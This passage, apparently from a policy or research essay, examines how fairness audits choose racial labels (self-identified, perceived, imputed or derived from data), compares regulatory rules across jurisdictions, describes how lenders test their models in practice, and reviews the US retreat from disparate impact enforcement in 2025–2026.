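Benthall and Haynes start with a list of yes-or-no facts about each person that bear on appearance, class and national origin. They add these up for each area and use principal component analysis to find the combination of facts that differs most between areas. Each person gets a score on that combination, and a threshold divides people into groups. A fairness constraint can then use these groups instead of race. They sketch a similar method for social networks, with pairs of acquaintances in place of areas.

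An invented example shows how the method works and how its result depends on the threshold and on the differences between areas. In one area, 70% of residents have dark skin and 60% have low incomes. In another, the figures are 10% and 20%. The areas differ by 60 points on skin and 40 on income, so the method gives dark skin a weight of 0.83 and low income a weight of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, the group consists of everyone with dark skin. With a threshold of 0.5, it also includes light-skinned people with low incomes. If the areas had differed by 20 points on skin and 60 on income, the weights would be 0.32 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.7 would then include everyone with a low income, whatever their skin colour, and exclude dark-skinned people with higher incomes.

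Benthall and Haynes say they have not implemented or tested the design, and they anticipate that the groups might not match recognised races. They would regard a segregated group that isn't listed on any form as a discovery, which is fair. But they propose checking the groups against people's racial labels, so someone would still have to collect those labels.

Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but object to replacing race with race-like groups. They argue that race exists as a way people sort one another, so an audit that uses a substitute doesn't measure what it should. Groups based on where people live may also mean little in a courtroom or a workplace. And people will interpret the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry estimates, despite geneticists' warnings.

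The method does poorly on decisions made on sight, because a doorman, for example, doesn't know where the people in the queue live. It is more promising for a lender's files. A model that disadvantages residents of segregated areas may do so through a mixture of income, origin and address, and groups built from that mixture could expose it. The method is worth trying alongside racial labels, but an auditor who used it instead of them couldn't say whether Black applicants had done worse.

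Doh and colleagues also want to drop racial categories, but would measure the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, spoken language or nationality. Affected communities and experts would help choose them. This approach suits decisions made on sight or by telephone, where the other person may be reacting to a trait like accent. It also works better in countries that don't use American categories. It is less suited to decisions made from a file, which may record none of these traits but still reflect the effects of race through a postcode. Hanna and colleagues warn against equating race with physical appearance, given the history of measuring faces to rank people.

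Both proposals have another drawback in the United States, where discrimination law protects people by race and an employer in New York has to publish ratios by racial category. The critics may have more influence on research, where nobody imposes the categories. Abdu (2023) describes algorithmic fairness researchers as shaping racial classification, alongside the state.

### What "because of race" refers to

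People disagree about which label to use partly because they disagree about what it means for race to cause a decision. Saying that a manager rejected someone because of her race seems to mean that he would have hired her if she had been of another race but otherwise the same. Some statisticians doubt that this comparison makes sense, because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment.

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, as summarised by Hanna and colleagues, treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a composite of elements such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which a researcher can vary. A name-swap test varies only the name. On this view, the auditor should ask which elements the decision-maker could have reacted to and choose a label that reflects them. For a landlord on the telephone, that label is the race a listener would infer from the person's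 voice.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann thinks the bundle can't be taken apart this way. Race shapes where people live, how schools treat them and what their names suggest, so two people could be "identical except for race" only if race had never meant anything for either of them. She thinks name-swap tests can still supply evidence for a moral judgement about how someone treats people, but she denies that they isolate the effect of race. The philosopher Lily Hu applies the point to algorithms. If race consists partly of such social facts, then a decision based on a feature correlated with race can sometimes itself be a decision based on race.

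The difference matters in practice when an auditor adjusts for other variables. Suppose the accounts job has a 15-point gap between White and Black applicants, which shrinks to 3 points among applicants from the same schools and neighbourhoods. If school and neighbourhood are separate from race, only 3 points are left to explain. If they are part of what race consists of, the adjustment has removed most of what the auditor was looking for. Using perceived labels instead of self-identified ones wouldn't settle whether school and neighbourhood are part of race.

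An auditor can avoid the worst mistake without resolving the philosophical debate by reporting the gap with and without adjustment and explaining why each variable is in the model. A disparate impact claim doesn't require her to isolate a pure effect of race. A disparate treatment claim is more demanding because it depends on the decision-maker's reasons, so the label has to match the race he perceived.

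### What existing rules require

Governments have had to choose labels too, and they have not chosen alike.

| Rule | Label required | If the person doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| US mortgage reporting | Self-identified | Lender records race from appearance or surname if the applicant applied in person |
| Other US consumer lending | Usually none; lenders may not ask | Lenders impute |
| New York City hiring audits | Source not specified; imputed labels not allowed | Auditor reports the number of unknowns |
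| California police stops | Officer's perception | Officer may not ask |
| Ontario's data standards | Self-identified; observer-assigned for some services | Answering is voluntary |
| Police searches in England and Wales | Self-defined, plus the officer's perception if different | Officer's perception remains |
| EU AI Act | Not specified | Not specified |

Regulation C, the US rule on mortgage data, requires lenders to ask applicants their race, but applicants can decline to answer. If an applicant declines in person, the lender must record her race based on her appearance or surname and flag that it did so. If she declines online, no race is recorded. The published race column therefore mixes self-identified and ascribed labels, and auditors should use the flag to separate them.

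In most other lending, Regulation B forbids lenders from asking applicants their race, except to test themselves for discrimination. Few lenders use this exception.

California and Texas have opposite rules for recording a driver's race at traffic stops. Texas told its troopers to ask drivers their race after the scandal over mislabelled searches. California requires officers to record the race they perceive and forbids them to ask. California's label is better for detecting bias in whom officers search, provided they record it honestly, but Texas's is harder to manipulate. California's figures are also not directly comparable with census data.

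Ontario's standards, issued in 2018 under the province's Anti-Racism Act, start with self-identification. Respondents read that society often describes people by race, then choose the category that best describes them. This wording nudges them towards answering according to how others see them. For some purposes the province collects the observer's view instead. Police reports on the use of force, for example, record the race the officer perceived.

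The code of practice for police searches in England and Wales comes closest to keeping both labels. The officer notes the person's self-defined ethnicity and, if it differs, the ethnicity the officer perceived. In principle, an auditor can build a transition table from these records, but the self-defined list is much longer than the officers' list. An officer who has just heard someone's answer may also copy it instead of recording a first impression.

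Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article doesn't specify whether the label should come from the person or an observer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to process sensitive data to other systems and postponing the obligations for high-risk systems, so auditors should check which text is in force when they rely on the Act.

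### How lenders test in practice

The law requires lenders to produce results broken down by race but discourages them from asking about it. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Eight described BISG as the industry standard, which it became largely because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a paper indicating that lenders could use it.

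Because regulators accept BISG estimates of race, lenders have little reason to collect self-identified race, even where the self-testing exception would let them. Black and colleagues call this a perverse incentive. The acceptance of BISG has helped prolong the lack of data it was meant to address.

Testing usually starts with the inputs. Staff sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, according to whether they have a clear link to credit or look like proxies for race. Staff then test the models that affect customers most for disparate impact, often using impact ratios. Practice varies widely. One lawyer's institution considers a model low-risk if the gaps in its predicted default rates are no larger than the historical gaps. Another lawyer's institution often skips the statistical test when a model uses ordinary credit data.

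Many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build the models, because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. A separate team tests the models for bias. Some engineers learned that they had to change a model but did not see the test results they needed to work out how. One institution lets its developers run an automatic bias estimate but limits how often, because enough runs could reveal the underlying labels.

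The law may not require so much caution. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that collecting racial data, auditing with it and removing an unfair obstacle are not in themselves discrimination. Whether using race is lawful depends on when and how it is used, and using it as an input to each prediction raises the hardest questions. The argument is persuasive for audits because they don't involve making decisions about individuals.

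If a test finds a disparity, lenders look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", one that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Most remove one input at a time and retrain. A few build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss of performance. Searching thousands of models is better in principle, but it makes the choice of label matter more. A lender that picks the model with the smallest BISG gap may help the people BISG labels Black more than the Black applicants in mostly White areas whom BISG misses.

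The interviews don't represent the whole industry. Black and colleagues spoke to nobody from small lenders or state regulators, and they finished before the CFPB changed its rules. Their participants said clearly that they did this work mainly because examiners checked it.

### Disparate impact law in late 2026

Those checks have largely stopped. An April 2025 executive order suggested that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution. According to Black and colleagues, the CFPB announced that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics, then removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

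Other agencies did much the same. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. O'Neil (2026), in *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, welcomed a further move by the department the following June. The Transportation Department announced that month that it was rescinding its own rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that fall harder on one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate impact cases, on the grounds that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race,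 according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

EEOC commissioners voted to rescind 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, Colvin (2026) reported in October in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. According to Law360, the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule.

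None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue. In lending, Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering disparate impact, whatever Regulation B now says. In their September guidance, the state attorneys general say that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that they will go on enforcing their own states' laws. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the attorneys general are parties to the dispute, but their point about the limits of agency power is well founded.

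The retreat has the greatest effect where only an agency could act. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under the disparate impact rules for recipients of federal money, so when the Education Department drops its rule, a parent can't bring a federal disparate impact claim instead. Employers and lenders still face private suits, and companies that operate in Massachusetts or California also face state enforcement. New York City's hiring audits don't depend on the four-fifths rule, because the city requires employers to publish the ratios without setting a pass mark.

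### Matching the label to the question

Which label an audit should use depends on what could have influenced the decision and on what the auditor will compare the result with. Neither the statutes nor the agencies' withdrawals settle the choice.

| Audit question | Label to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does a manager, host or doorman treat people differently on sight? | Perceived race, from an observer who sees what the decision-maker saw | The observer sees more, less or something else |
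| Do police search some groups on weaker suspicion? | The officer's perception, checked against people's own answers | Officers may change the entry after the search |
| Does a model that scores files select groups at different rates? | Self-identified race, collected before the decision | People who don't answer may have fared differently |
| Does a reader or language model react to names? | The race a name suggests | Names also suggest class and birthplace |
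| Does a lender without racial data approve groups unequally? | Imputed probabilities, checked against a self-identified sample | Errors follow neighbourhood and income, and can distort the gap in either direction |
| Do applicants reflect the local population? | Self-identified race, in the census categories | The two forms may group people differently |
| Does face software fail more often for some people? | Skin tone together with self-reported race or ancestry | The two overlap, so the cause may stay unclear |
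| Does an image generator leave groups out? | Perceived race, with the baseline converted to the same label | The classifier's own errors look like the generator's |
| Why do people who identify the same way get different results? | Both labels | Few people in each combination |
| Does a system harm a segregated group that no form lists? | Groups detected from the data, alongside racial labels | The groups may follow income, and nobody has shown that the method works |
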